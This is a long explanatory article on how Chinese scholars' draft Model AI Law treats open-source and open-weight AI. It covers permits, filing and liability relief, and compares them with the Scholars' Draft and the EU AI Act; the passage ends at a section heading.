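# Open-source AI in the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences' Model AI Law

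## What is the Model AI Law, and what would it require of AI developers?

The Model AI Law (MAIL) is a draft statute that a group of Chinese scholars wrote as a proposal for China's legislators, and it has no legal force. The group's leader is Zhou Hui, deputy director of the Cyber and Information Law Research Office at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research institution in Beijing. If China enacted the draft, companies would need a government permit for the riskiest AI and would have to register much of the rest. They would also have to meet requirements on testing, risk control and transparency. Version 2.0, from April 2024, added a proposal to reduce the legal liability of people who release AI free of charge and as open source, meaning that anyone may use, change and pass on its code and usually its trained parameters.

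### Authors and versions

Version 1.0 appeared in August 2023 and came from a CASS research project on AI ethics review and regulation that Zhou chaired. Introducing DigiChina's forum of first reactions, *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China's Artificial Intelligence Law* (2023), Graham Webster noted that the drafters meant their text as a reference for legislative work and already expected to write a version 2.0. A smaller update, version 1.1, followed on 7 September 2023, according to the law firm Akin Gump's notice *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023).

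CASS and the Internet Society of China presented version 2.0 of the Model AI Law on 16 April 2024 at a conference they held with several universities. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) reported that the main additions concerned open source and intellectual property. The drafting group had grown by then, and MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reported that its members came from 20 academies and universities and one company, and that some of them advised the government on AI legislation.

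The Chinese text of version 3.0 came out on 29 March 2025, according to AI Safety in China, the newsletter of the AI safety organisation Concordia AI. The multilingual edition, *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0* by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, is dated 28 June 2025 and lists 30 authors.

### The government's own AI law

In its legislative plan for 2023, the State Council, China's cabinet, included submitting a draft AI law to the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the country's top legislature. Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor, describes this in *人工智能法* ("Artificial Intelligence Law"), a collection of short essays by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024). The plan for 2024 again called for a draft within the year, according to Akin Gump's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024). The plan for 2025 dropped the draft law and mentioned only legislative efforts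 for the healthy development of AI. Many observers took this to mean that China had paused the project, according to *AI Governance in Higher Education* (2025).

Since then the legislature has dealt with AI piecemeal. In October 2025 China revised its Cybersecurity Law, adding an article on AI that commits the state to support research, improve ethics guidelines and strengthen risk monitoring, according to a later issue of AI Safety in China. Lawmakers reviewed a draft revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law in August 2026 that has a chapter on autonomous vehicles, according to Xinhua's *China mulls road safety law revisions, law against cross-border corruption* (2026).

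The Chinese government is again talking about a general AI law. *中國人工智能立法* (2026) ("AI Legislation in China"), an essay from June 2026, begins with the government's stated intention to step up legislative research on AI and move the drafting forward. Wang (2026), of the CASS Institute of Law, described China's AI rules as scattered across many laws and called for a dedicated AI law in *可信任导向下人工智能立法的目的重构与规范展开*, an article on trust as the purpose of AI legislation. There is still no sign of a bill. In early November 2026, the Standing Committee considered bills on cross-border corruption, Antarctic activities, water and public-interest litigation. The only AI item in Xinhua's *Chinese legislators hear reports on bill deliberations* (2026) was a treaty to found a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. Lawmakers ratified it on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law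 against cross-border corruption* (2026).

It is hard to predict how much a scholars' draft can shape the eventual law. Webster pointed out that some feed directly into official bills, but also gave a discouraging example from CASS itself. A team there wrote a draft personal information law in 2005 at a government office's request. The effort then stalled for years, and little of that draft is visible in the law that took effect in 2021. The Model AI Law also has a competitor, the equally unofficial *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (Scholars' Draft) of March 2024, whose drafting group includes the law professors Zhang and Yang.

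### Open-source software, open-source AI and open-weight models

Open-source software is software whose source code anyone may read, use, change and redistribute under a public licence. This definition is hard to apply to AI because a trained model's behaviour depends mostly on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers set during training. Someone who has only the code cannot run the model. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition* starts from the principle that AI needs at least the same essential freedoms as software. According to *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025), the European Union's AI Act uses a less demanding test for general-purpose models, which requires an open licence and public parameters, including the weights. The consultancy inno3 objects that this test guarantees neither access to the training data nor a practical chance of rebuilding the model. The least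 demanding label, "open-weight", means that people can download the parameters, whether or not the developer has published the data and code. Chinese researchers have not settled on a definition either, and *Open-Source AI* (2025), a report from Shanghai Jiao Tong University, describes considerable disagreement. Version 3.0 of the Model AI Law defines open-source AI, which version 1.0 did not.

### Permits and filing

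Version 1.0 shows what the drafters wanted to require of everyone before they wrote any special rule for open source. DigiChina's *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023) provides the full text in English.

The Model AI Law's main instrument is a "negative list" of AI products and services that nobody may develop or offer without a permit. A national AI office would write and update the list, weighing how important a kind of AI is to the economy and society and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, tampered with or misused it. The draft does not include a list. In the DigiChina forum, Jason Zhou of Concordia AI called the draft "hazy" on what would count as high risk, and thought the balance between innovation and safety would depend on what regulators put on the list.

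Article 24 requires a permit for research and development as well as provision, so a laboratory would need one before it began work on a listed system. Under Article 25, the applicant must be a legal person established in China, with a Chinese citizen in charge. It must also have specialist staff, systems for quality management and ethics review, emergency plans, premises and funding. A company can meet these conditions, but a lone programmer or a loose international community of volunteers cannot, because neither is a legal person established in China. Permit holders must also apply again when technical improvements, new uses or new groups of users change the risk, which is awkward for developers who have put a model up for download and do not know who is running it.

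AI outside the list needs no advance permission. Its provider must file with the authorities within ten working days of launch, giving contact details, the product's name, field of application and algorithm types, and a safety self-assessment. The authorities then have 30 working days to issue a filing number, which the provider must display on its website or app.

### Duties of developers and providers

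Some duties apply to everyone who builds or offers AI, whether or not it is on the list. Article 33 requires developers and providers to run security tests before they put AI into use or on the market, keep records that let them trace faults, and repair vulnerabilities. Article 34 covers incidents, and its duties include suspending or withdrawing AI while a problem remains unsolved. Developers must also take measures against harmful bias in training data and model design.

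Article 38 sets different risk management duties for providers and developers. A provider must identify, assess and control risks over the whole life of the product and keep the records for at least three years. A developer must do the same for the research stage, from design and data collection to testing, and must share its risk records with providers, subject to trade secret protection. Other duties apply only to providers, who must tell people that they are dealing with an AI, explain decisions that strongly affect someone's interests, commission or conduct an audit at least every two years, and keep automatically generated logs. The drafters clearly had hosted services in mind, since someone who posts a model for others to run on their own computers has no activity to log.

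Article 43 adds special duties for developers of foundation models, the large general models on which others build products. (Jason Zhou noted that the draft leaves the term undefined.) These developers must:

- run a security risk management system, and manage the model and its data under national rules;
- write fair and open rules of use that state the duties of those who build on the model, and not abuse a dominant market position;
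- help those other developers and providers to meet their own duties;
- cut off service to any that seriously break the law;
- set up an independent supervisory body made up mainly of outsiders, and publish a social responsibility report every year.

These requirements apply whether or not the developer charges for the model. For a small team that gives its model away, the supervisory body alone could be a serious expense, and the cut-off duty depends on the developer having a service it can switch off.

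### Penalties and the burden of proof

Under Article 61, the authority would first order a correction, issue a warning, confiscate illegal gains and suspend or end the product. A developer or provider that refused to comply could be fined up to 1 million yuan. In serious cases, the fine could reach 50 million yuan or 4% of the previous year's revenue, and the authority could also halt the business or have its licence revoked. Managers and staff directly responsible would be fined personally, up to 1 million yuan in serious cases.

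Article 61 punishes breaches of Articles 34 to 51, so, read literally, it sets no fine for skipping the security tests in Article 33. Article 63 separately penalizes work without a permit, again by up to 4% of revenue, but it cites Article 32, which covers requests for clarification, where it apparently means Article 24. For a volunteer project with no revenue, 4% is zero, so the project would have to worry about the 50 million yuan ceiling, which does not depend on revenue.

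Version 1.0 also allows some leniency for everyone. When setting a fine, the authority must consider the offender's intent, remedial steps and adherence to standards. Article 69 exempts an offender from administrative punishment if its compliance programme passes an evaluation.

Article 66 makes a developer or provider civilly liable when it has failed to meet its obligations under the law and its AI infringes someone's personal rights and interests and causes damage. It must pay compensation unless it can prove that it was not at fault. Normally the injured person has to prove fault, but here the breach shifts that burden to the defendant, who knows how the system was built. Suppose a chatbot spreads a damaging falsehood about someone, and its developer never did the risk management that Article 38 requires. The developer would have to prove that it had not been careless, without the victim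 first having to show how carelessness in training led to the falsehood. Because Article 66 covers any breach of the law, it also applies to a failure to run security tests, which Article 61 leaves out.

### Open source in version 1.0

The Model AI Law has supported open source since its first version. Article 16 of version 1.0, which is mostly about computing infrastructure, encourages universities, research institutes and companies to build open-source development platforms and open-source communities. This is the only mention of open source in that version, and it does not exempt anyone from any duty.

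Article 71 defines a provider as anyone who offers AI commercially or offers it to the public "regardless of whether it is for commercial purposes". It defines AI to include models themselves, and developers as those who only do research and development. Under these definitions, a group of students who train a model and keep it in the laboratory are developers, but they very probably become providers on the day they post it for free download. They would then have to file, audit, keep logs and inform users much as a company does.

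### What version 2.0 changed

Zhou described version 2.0 in an essay for the collection by Yang and colleagues. This version keeps the negative list, with permits for both development and provision. It relaxes the filing requirement so that only providers above a certain number of users must file, and those who only do research and development are exempt. The students would therefore not have to file while their model had few users, whether or not it was open source. Zhou's essay doesn't specify the threshold or how to count the users of a model that people download and run themselves.

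The general duties remain, including fairness, explainability, ethics review and security throughout a system's life, with stricter duties for AI on the negative list. Zhou also wanted special rules for foundation model development. The liability chapter adds an exemption for those who acted with due diligence, in addition to the conditional relief for free and open-source AI. The essay does not cover the size of fines or who must prove fault, so the 50 million yuan ceiling and the reversed burden of proof are certain only for version 1.0. Version 3.0 kept the permit system for high-risk uses and, according to AI Safety in China, did not significantly refine the earlier safety proposals.

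## What does the draft offer open-source developers, and on what conditions?

Under certain conditions, Version 2.0 would reduce or waive the legal liability of people who release AI free of charge and as open source. It would also encourage and support open-source projects. Free release apparently would not exempt anyone from permits or filing. Version 3.0 proposed further incentives and a copyright rule for training open-source models.

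### Who would get the liability relief

In the collection by Yang and colleagues, Zhou summarized the rule as covering those who provide AI that is both free and open source. Zhou's stated aim was a more relaxed policy environment for open-source work.

A developer has to meet both requirements, so one that offers a free app but keeps the code secret does not qualify, and neither does one that charges for its source code. Zhou's wording does not limit the relief to volunteers, universities or small firms, so a large technology company could claim it too.

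Zhou does not list the conditions, but a 2025 overview by Wang, Zhu and colleagues, *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, may indicate what they are. Most of the names on the overview also appear on the author list of version 3.0. Wang, Zhu and colleagues write that the Model AI Law provides exemptions for those who actively take compliance measures, so that developers can innovate without a disproportionate fear of punishment. This describes the draft's liability rules in general. If the open-source rule follows the same idea, a developer who gives a model away would also need some evidence of safety work, such as test records or a risk assessment.

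The amount of evidence open-source developers must provide matters because version 2.0 also has a general exemption for those who acted with due diligence. If open-source developers had to prove due diligence for relief, the general exemption would already cover them and the special rule would add almost nothing. The special rule helps them only if it requires less, such as a clear public description of what the model does and its known risks.

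It is also unclear how much relief developers would get. A waiver would remove all of a developer's liability, while a reduction could still leave a volunteer owing money. Zhou writes that developers "may" get relief, which suggests that a court or regulator would decide case by case. The relief could plausibly cover fines as well as compensation, since Zhou refers to liability in general and version 1.0's liability provisions covered both.

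### Permits and filing

The liability relief matters once something has gone wrong. The permit requirement applies earlier, and Zhou mentions no exception for open source, so a developer planning to give a listed system away would still need a permit.

Filing under version 2.0 depends on the number of users, and Zhou again mentions no open-source exception, so the draft could be stricter than China's current practice. Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025) reports on a *Science* article by a team led from Tongji University. According to the article, developers do not have to file when they release a model on the code and model-sharing sites GitHub or Hugging Face, or use it only for academic purposes. Under version 2.0, the same release might require filing once enough people used the model, unless the authorities counted only the users of hosted services.

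### Support for open-source projects

Zhou also lists several kinds of support. The law would:

- encourage open-source development platforms, communities and projects;
- encourage people to set up open-source AI foundations;
- provide compliance guidance written specially for open source;
- encourage government bodies to buy open-source AI products and services that meet national standards.

When version 2.0 came out, the economist Liu Gang told Global Times that the communities and the guidelines for companies were among its improvements.

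The compliance guidance may be the most useful item for small developers. Someone who only posts a model could learn from it which tests to run and what to document. It could also explain the conditions for liability relief, though Zhou does not connect the guidance to that relief.

A foundation can hold a project's money and sign its contracts. If it was registered in China, it might also be able to apply for the permits that a loose community of volunteers could not get under version 1.0.

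The financial measures mostly favour companies. Government purchases would benefit firms that sell products or services built on open models more than the volunteers who wrote the code. Version 2.0 also proposes tax credits for developers and providers that spend money on AI safety, whether or not their work is open source. A volunteer who earns nothing from a project would have little tax to offset with the credit.

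Zhou suggests two further measures for developers generally. One would relax their personal data duties while they develop foundation models. The other would make it easier to train on copyrighted works through fair use, which requires neither permission nor payment, and statutory licences, which normally require payment but not permission.

### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 puts more weight on small and medium-sized companies. According to Zhou and colleagues, its support for them would include tax incentives, third-party evaluation systems and open-source incentives. An outside evaluation could help a small developer without a compliance department show that it follows the rules.

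The new version also has a "safe harbour" for generative AI (AI that produces text, images or other content). A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it follows set steps. The usual form on the internet is notice and takedown, which protects a website from liability for infringing material its users post if it removes the material after a complaint. Cheng Ying, an engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, had proposed a notice-and-takedown rule for AI in the collection by Yang and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues justify their own safe harbour by citing cases in which the cause of the harm is uncertain or many parties contributed to it.

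They present the safe harbour as new, but MLex's *China's AI law academic proposal highlights fair-use, safe harbor rules* describes version 3.0 as strengthening a safe harbour that covers generative AI service providers' liability for infringement. Either way, notice and takedown would suit hosted services, which can block an output after a complaint. Someone who has only posted a model's weights cannot block outputs from copies on other people's computers and would have to rely on the open-source relief.

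MLex also reports that version 3.0 would clarify how fair use applies to the training of open-source foundation models. Such a rule might contain conditions like those in Cheng's essay, which would allow training on a copyrighted work if the use transformed the work, did not interfere with its normal exploitation and did not unreasonably harm the rights holder. Authors would keep their right to be named.

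A copyright rule would help developers earlier than the liability relief, when they choose their training data. Because the rule would apply before a model is released, a company could train one on the understanding that it would be open source and then keep the weights to itself. A workable rule would have to settle whether the company then owes anything to the authors whose work it used.

### Three cases

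Suppose a volunteer writes a small program that removes duplicate text from training data and posts it free on GitHub. The program is open source only if the volunteer attaches a suitable licence. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) notes that some models on GitHub have no free and open-source licence, and that computer scientists find correct licensing difficult.

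The program is unlikely to be on the negative list, and with few users it would not need filing. If a company used it to build a medical chatbot that gave a patient dangerous advice, the volunteer's part in the harm would be remote, but the outcome of any lawsuit might depend on the conditions for relief. The volunteer could easily describe what the program does and where it fails, but would find it much harder to prove that a full compliance system is in place. It would make sense to require less of someone who publishes one component than of someone who releases a complete AI system, but Zhou's summary does not make that distinction.

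In the second case, a company posts the weights of a large language model for free download and also sells access to the model on its own servers. The company would get no open-source relief for the hosted service because customers pay for it. It would have to file once the service had enough users, and would probably face special duties as the developer of a foundation model.

Suppose a company offers a model's weights, but not its training data, as a free download and also sells access to the model as a paid service. The download might qualify for relief if weights without training data count as open source, but it is harder to determine whether the model is "free". On one reading, the relief depends on how each copy reaches the user, so the company would have some protection when a downloaded copy causes harm, but none when its paid service does. On a stricter reading, even the download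 would not count as free, because it advertises the paid service. Zhou does not define "free", but the first reading fits the wording better, since Zhou refers to the *way* in which someone provides AI.

Finally, suppose another firm downloads this model, trains it further on legal documents and sells it as an assistant for lawyers. Because the firm charges for the service, it would get no open-source relief and would have all of a provider's duties. If the assistant harmed someone after the firm had neglected those duties, and version 1.0's fault rule still applied, the firm would have to prove that it was not at fault. It could try to blame the original model, but the company that released the weights might claim its own open-source relief.

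In practice, these rules would shift responsibility towards the business that sells the final product. Chinese case law shows signs of the same tendency. According to a Just Security analysis, the reasoning in one infringement ruling suggests that modifying a model and using it commercially can turn a fairly neutral technology provider into an active contributor to infringement. The safe harbour in version 3.0 might protect such a firm against some complaints about infringing outputs, but the fair-use rule probably would not cover its extra training if it kept the adapted model closed.

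### The Scholars' Draft

The rival Scholars' Draft takes a simpler approach. Zhang, one of its drafters, wrote in the collection by Yang and colleagues that an AI law should exempt scientific research and free, open-source AI. In the same collection, Han Xuzhi, of the institute that published the draft on its WeChat account, argued for excluding pure research, free open-source release, personal or household use, and military AI from the law's scope. With an exclusion like this, the volunteer would not have to prove anything to qualify and would have no filing duty under the AI law.

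The Scholars' Draft also omits the negative list. Wang and colleagues explain that developers could start work without prior approval and would take on extra duties only if their system counted as "critical AI". Zhang includes in this category AI used in critical infrastructure, AI with a major effect on people's lives, freedom or dignity, and foundation models above a certain level of capability. Developers and providers of critical AI would have to assess and disclose risks and prepare for emergencies.

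A powerful model that its developer gives away could fall under both the exemption and the critical AI rules. Zhang does not explain which would prevail. Han's exclusion has no capability limit, so it would put even the most powerful model outside the law as long as the model was free and open source.

Zhang proposes an explicit rule that whoever builds a product on someone else's foundation model, open source or not, is legally responsible for the result, while the model's provider keeps an "appropriate" duty of care. The firm with the legal assistant would therefore be the main defendant. Wang and colleagues add that an injured person would normally have to prove fault, but for critical AI the developer would have to prove it was not at fault.

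The duty of care is hard to reconcile with a complete exclusion from the AI law. If the law does not apply to free open-source models, their developers' duty of care would have to come from other law, such as the general rules on compensation for harm. Zhang's essay does not resolve this conflict.

### The EU AI Act

Version 2.0 of the Model AI Law keeps most regulatory duties in place for open-source developers but reduces the consequences they face for a failure. The EU AI Act, in force since August 2024, takes almost the opposite approach. It offers these developers relief from regulatory duties and leaves compensation for victims to other laws.

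The Act treats AI systems and general-purpose models differently. Article 2(12) exempts systems released under free and open-source licences, unless they are high-risk or fall under another exception. The exemption could cover an open-source tool that sorts photographs, but probably not one that screens job applicants.

The EU AI Act's *Article 53* requires providers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation on training, testing and evaluation results for the authorities, and to give information to companies that want to build the model into their own systems. Open models are exempt from these two duties if their developers publish the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. Under *Recital 102*, such publication should count as a high level of transparency. Developers of open models must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training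 content.

The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models. According to *Recital 104*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, openness is not a sufficient reason to excuse the provider of such a model from its obligations. The company in the second case would lose the exemption if its model were powerful enough, even if it sold nothing.

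The Act also gives more guidance on what "free" means. Under Recital 103, the open-source exceptions do not cover AI components that are supplied for a price or otherwise monetised. Posting a model on an open repository does not count as monetisation, as *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) points out. The recital at least makes clear that the exceptions depend on how a developer earns money from a model, a question that Zhou's summary leaves open.

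*Comparative Global AI Regulation* calls the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions wide-ranging, but Kazeeva (2026), in *Perspectives for Open Source AI*, finds them very limited. Kazeeva objects that the Act never precisely defines open-source AI systems and so encourages "openish" ones, and concludes that it discourages people from contributing to and maintaining open-source projects based in Europe. For developers of powerful models, Kazeeva's assessment is more convincing, because the exemptions do not cover high-risk systems or models that pose systemic risk.

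Zhou mentions no similar capability limit on the liability relief in version 2.0. The negative list could partly serve the same purpose if the national AI office put the most powerful models on it. Their developers would then need a permit, but could still ask for reduced liability after releasing them.

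## Why treat open-source developers more lightly, and do the reasons hold?

The drafters favor lighter treatment mainly because they believe open-source AI speeds up technical progress and helps smaller companies. Other Chinese lawyers also argue that lighter treatment is fair, because someone who gives a model away cannot control what strangers do with it. Chinese companies have released many leading open models since 2024 without a statutory liability exemption, which suggests that large firms do not need one. The fairness argument is stronger, especially for volunteers, but existing law may already address much of this concern.

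### The drafters' reasons

Zhou justified the open-source rule only briefly when presenting version 2.0. In the collection by Yang and colleagues, Zhou treated open source as one form of innovation and wrote that an AI law should remove obstacles to development and leave room for mistakes when people apply new technology.

Zhou made a fuller case in a separate article, *开源人工智能模型的法律治理* (2024) ("Legal Governance of Open-Source AI Models"). Zhou argues that open source is reshaping industry and producing new business models, and that AI is developing quickly because open source pools resources and helps people collaborate. Despite these benefits, Zhou wants open models regulated through clear risk management duties and a negative list.

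Fu Hongyu, one of the drafters of version 3.0, thinks openness itself helps control risk. According to a June 2026 newsletter from the research firm China Policy, Fu argued in 2025 that regulators should not simply copy the rules for closed models, because in open projects developers police themselves, outsiders inspect the work and people find vulnerabilities sooner. Fu would still sort open-source AI by risk and divide responsibility among developers, deployers, platforms and users. Fu also works for the research institute of Alibaba, which publishes open models and so would benefit from lighter rules.

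Other drafters put more weight on regulation. In a 2025 article, Liu Jinrui, who is also on version 3.0's author list, called for "necessary" rules on releasing large models under open-source licences. The article, *生成式大模型沿人工智能价值链的风险共治*, is about sharing the management of AI risks along the supply chain.

A survey in the Shanghai Jiao Tong University report *Open-Source AI* supports the argument about cost better than Fu's argument about safety. The researchers, who included Fu, collected 1,136 responses in July 2025 through the Chinese model-sharing site ModelScope. Lower cost was a reason to choose open AI for 56% of respondents and closed AI for 29%. Control of security risks was a reason to choose closed AI for 43% and open AI for 32%, even though respondents were recruited on an open-source platform.

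### Why others in China support open source

Cheng, the engineer who proposed a notice-and-takedown rule, argued more directly that China needs to catch up. In the collection by Yang and colleagues, Cheng warned that uniform regulation could slow China's AI industry while it is still behind. Cheng added that small firms know little about the current rules, so treating every company alike can favor the largest.

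The Communist Party journal *Qiushi* has published similar arguments about cost. In a February 2025 *Qiushi* article cited by China Policy, Gao Wen of the Chinese Academy of Engineering wrote that DeepSeek was popular because open source lets developers adapt a model for a special purpose without paying the full cost of training one. A May 2026 report in the journal described open source as a way to spread costs among many participants and raise total output.

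For the government, open models also help make up for a shortage of computing power. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, write that Chinese companies release their models and let developers around the world improve them, which partly offsets American restrictions on chip exports. Chinese chipmakers can also adapt their hardware to a model once they have its weights. The legal scholars Zhang Huibin and Xu Lei make the same two points in *从代码开源到权重开放* (2026) ("From Open-Source Code to Open Weights"). With the weights, government offices, banks and the military can also run a model offline, without a supplier who could cut them off.

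Companies mostly release open models to win customers. In Alibaba's *Joe Tsai on the Future of Open-Source AI*, the firm's chairman explained that it gives away its Qwen models and earns money when people train and run AI on its cloud servers. Li Zixuan, a product director at the Chinese developer Zhipu, told an interviewer that DeepSeek's success had changed management's mind about open release. Cheung and Wang report that Li expected openness to make Zhipu famous and bring in paying users later. Li also thought that American customers would not trust a Chinese company's models unless they were open.

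### Chinese open models since 2024

DeepSeek released its open-weight model R1 in January 2025, nine months after version 2.0 of the Model AI Law. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, judged that DeepSeek's rise had restored Chinese leaders' confidence in the country's AI, although a weak economy threatened funding for it.

Use of Chinese open models then grew quickly. Cheung and Wang report that downloads of Chinese open models overtook those of American ones for the first time in 2025. Developers have made more than 100,000 derivatives of Qwen, the largest family of models on Hugging Face. Singapore's national AI programme built one of its models on Qwen.

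By June 2026, seven of the world's ten best open-source models came from China, according to China Policy. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which ranked first on a leaderboard for frontend coding (building the parts of a website or app that users see). Moonshot published the full weights later that month.

China's AI industry still has far less money and hardware than its American competitors. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5% of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. Cheung and Wang add that the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while their Chinese counterparts spent less than $40 billion. This gap helps explain why China's government values open models so much. It also means that an open-source policy can help China catch up but won't be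 enough on its own.

### Did these companies need an exemption?

China had no general AI law when these models came out, so their developers released them without the liability relief that the Model AI Law proposes. They did so for commercial reasons that have little to do with liability.

Companies also keep many of their models closed for commercial reasons. ByteDance does not release the weights of its Doubao models, and Alibaba sells access to Qwen 3 Max without releasing its weights. Cheung and Wang recount Chinese media reports from January 2026 of a disagreement at Alibaba, in which the technical team wanted to release the weights in full and managers cared more about revenue from paid access. A liability exemption would not replace that revenue.

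Long and colleagues at the Chinese Academy of Sciences list obstacles to open-source AI in China in *关于构建我国人工智能开源创新生态体系的建议* (2025), a set of policy proposals. These include a lack of detailed policy, dependence on foreign software and code-sharing sites, too few skilled people, poor training data and weak business models. They do not list legal liability, though they do recommend fairly relaxed regulation. In the Shanghai Jiao Tong University survey, 23% of respondents named compliance problems as a major obstacle to the adoption of open-source AI, fewer than chose unknown safety risks (37%) or the limited extent of openness (36%).

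This evidence is weaker for small developers. Alibaba can afford lawyers and a lost lawsuit, but a student might decide not to publish a model for fear of being sued. Download figures would not show that decision, and the survey covered obstacles to using open-source AI rather than releasing it.

The Model AI Law would also change the law for everyone who releases a model. Version 1.0 would have required developers who breached their duties to prove that they were not at fault. None of the companies above faced that rule under a general AI law when they released their models, and some might hesitate to release models if it came into force. The exemption therefore makes more sense as protection against the draft's new liabilities than as a remedy for an existing shortage of open models.

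### Openness in the *Science* article

Some of the drafters credit China's success partly to its already lenient rules. Zhu Yue of Tongji University and Fu, who both helped draft version 3.0, make this case with colleagues in *China's emerging regulation toward an open future for AI*, the October 2025 *Science* article.

Xinhua reports that they describe a regulatory system with six pillars and call it notably effective at encouraging open-source innovation while controlling risks. Its features include the filing exemption for models that developers only post online, specialised internet courts that handle disputes over new technology efficiently, and a gradual route to market, like the road tests that driverless cars must pass before general sale. The article also covers plans for tighter oversight, such as compulsory ethics reviews for some high-risk work.

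Zhu and colleagues also make an international argument for openness. They believe that preventing reckless development and misuse of the most advanced AI will take both national institutions and international governance, that countries can build these only if they cooperate closely, and that cooperation depends on openness. This argument is much broader than the industrial one, but it supports sharing research and models generally and does not show that the people who share them should have less liability.

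The same problem affects their evidence from China. The filing exemption saves developers paperwork before a release, whereas the Model AI Law's relief would protect them after something had gone wrong. Even if the exemption has encouraged companies to publish models, the relief might add little. It is also hard to tell how much of the growth came from lenient rules, since Alibaba and Zhipu had good business reasons to publish their models anyway.

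### Control over a downloaded model

The legal argument for lighter treatment starts from developers' loss of control over a model once other people have downloaded it. In the collection by Yang and colleagues, Han argued that the law should exclude free open-source AI entirely, because those who release a model cannot effectively restrain what others do with it and because extra duties would damage the open-source community. Cheng recommended exempting open-source models from legal liability and dividing responsibility clearly between a base model's developers and those who build on it.

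Yao Xu of Fudan University makes a similar argument in an interview, *Legislative Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Requires an Iterative Approach* (2026). According to Yao, no country makes the developers of foundation models bear unlimited joint and several liability, under which a victim can demand full compensation from any one of the responsible parties. Most liability falls on the companies that offer products and applications. Anyone can download an open model, so it is hard to connect later problems with its developer. Yao says many people want developers to build safety valves into open models, but thinks this is still hard, both technically and as policy.

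Yao's views offer only doubtful support for the Model AI Law, however. In the interview, Yao argues against a comprehensive AI statute and in favour of quick adjustments to existing rules. And if most liability already falls on applications, a special exemption for open models would mainly give their developers more certainty.

Unpaid contributors have a further claim to protection. Hundreds of people may have worked on an open-source program, most of them without pay, and a court would struggle to identify whose change caused the harm. Even a volunteer who won the case might have to pay for a lawyer.

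This describes small software projects better than large AI models. *Open-Source AI* points out that people cannot easily write a large model together as they would a program, because models are too complex and too hard to interpret. China Policy adds that companies such as Huawei, Alibaba and Baidu build and maintain most Chinese open-source projects. One company usually chooses the training data, runs the tests and decides when to publish, though it has little control over what others do with the model afterwards. Lack of control is therefore a good reason to excuse a developer when someone else removes a model's safeguards, but a poor reason to excuse careless training.

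### The Ultraman judgment

A Chinese court has already considered the responsibilities of a company that adapts an open model. Just Security's *Open Questions for China's Open-Source AI Regulation* describes a Hangzhou Internet Court ruling, which it dates to February 2025, about images of the Japanese superhero Ultraman. The defendant's platform offered LoRA models, small add-ons that adapt an image generator to a particular style or character at low cost. Users made pictures that closely resembled Ultraman images to which the plaintiff held exclusive rights.

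The court found the platform liable for contributory infringement, or helping its users to infringe. The platform served the public directly, had modified the open-source model for specific uses and made money from the results. The court concluded that the platform should have understood what its service was likely to produce in those uses and had failed to take adequate steps against infringement.

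A developer who only posted the base model would do none of these three things. Under the court's reasoning, such a developer would probably owe a lighter duty of care, even without an open-source exemption. Zhang's proposed rule in the Scholars' Draft would produce nearly the same result.

But the defendant was the platform, so the court did not have to decide what the base model's developer owed to anyone. One Chinese court's judgment also does not generally bind the others. Responsibility is fairly easy to divide in copyright cases like this one, because a company that offers an Ultraman add-on should expect it to produce Ultraman. If a medical chatbot gave dangerous advice, it could be much harder to tell whether the mistake came from the base model or from the company's further training. Cheng notes that service providers often have weak control over the technology they use. The chatbot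 company might have had no practical way to find a flaw in the original weights.

### Two objections to a special rule

In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, the legal scholar Bryan Choi (2026) argues that giving something away should not excuse carelessness. Choi compares special treatment for open source to charitable immunity, an old doctrine that protected charities such as hospitals from negligence claims. American courts have largely abandoned it. Choi accepts that people who donate code or AI to the public mean well and do a lot of good, but argues that the usual reasons for requiring them to take care still apply.

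The best reply is that relief can be justified without appealing to generosity. A charity hospital supervises its doctors, but the developer of an open model cannot supervise the people who download it. The Model AI Law's relief is also conditional and may reduce liability rather than remove it, so it need not protect anyone who ignored obvious dangers. Choi could answer that liability under ordinary negligence law already depends on what a developer could reasonably have done. That answer is strong where the victim has to prove fault. It is weaker under version 1.0, which reverses the burden of proof, because a volunteer with no records might lose the case without having been careless.

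The other objection comes from Zheng, the law professor who described the State Council's legislative plans. In *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* (2024) ("Updating the Law on AI Product Liability"), Zheng finds no need for a separate open-source defence. Product liability makes a producer pay for harm from a defective product, usually without proof of carelessness, but the producer has defences. One applies if the defect did not exist when the product went into circulation. Another, the development risk defence, covers defects that nobody could have discovered with the scientific knowledge of the time. Zheng would adapt the first defence to AI that learns and receives updates, and limit the second according to how risky the AI is.

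These defences would already cover many open-source cases. If a company downloaded a sound model, trained it badly and sold the result, the original developer could argue that the defect arose later. A clear exemption could still help volunteers by ending a case sooner. A defence helps them only after someone has sued, and they may need expensive expert evidence to prove it.

A broad open-source exemption would make the most difference when the model was defective at release and its developer could have discovered the defect. Zheng's two defences would fail in that case, but the exemption could still protect the developer. However, the developer also has the weakest case for relief then, because better testing before release could have prevented the harm.

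## What risks would the exemption leave uncovered, and how has China responded to them?

The biggest uncovered risk is that nobody can recall a dangerous model once people have downloaded it. The Model AI Law might reduce the developer's liability in that case, but it provides no way to contain the harm. So far the Chinese government has let companies publish their strongest open models while it works on safety standards and export controls.

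### The takedown duty

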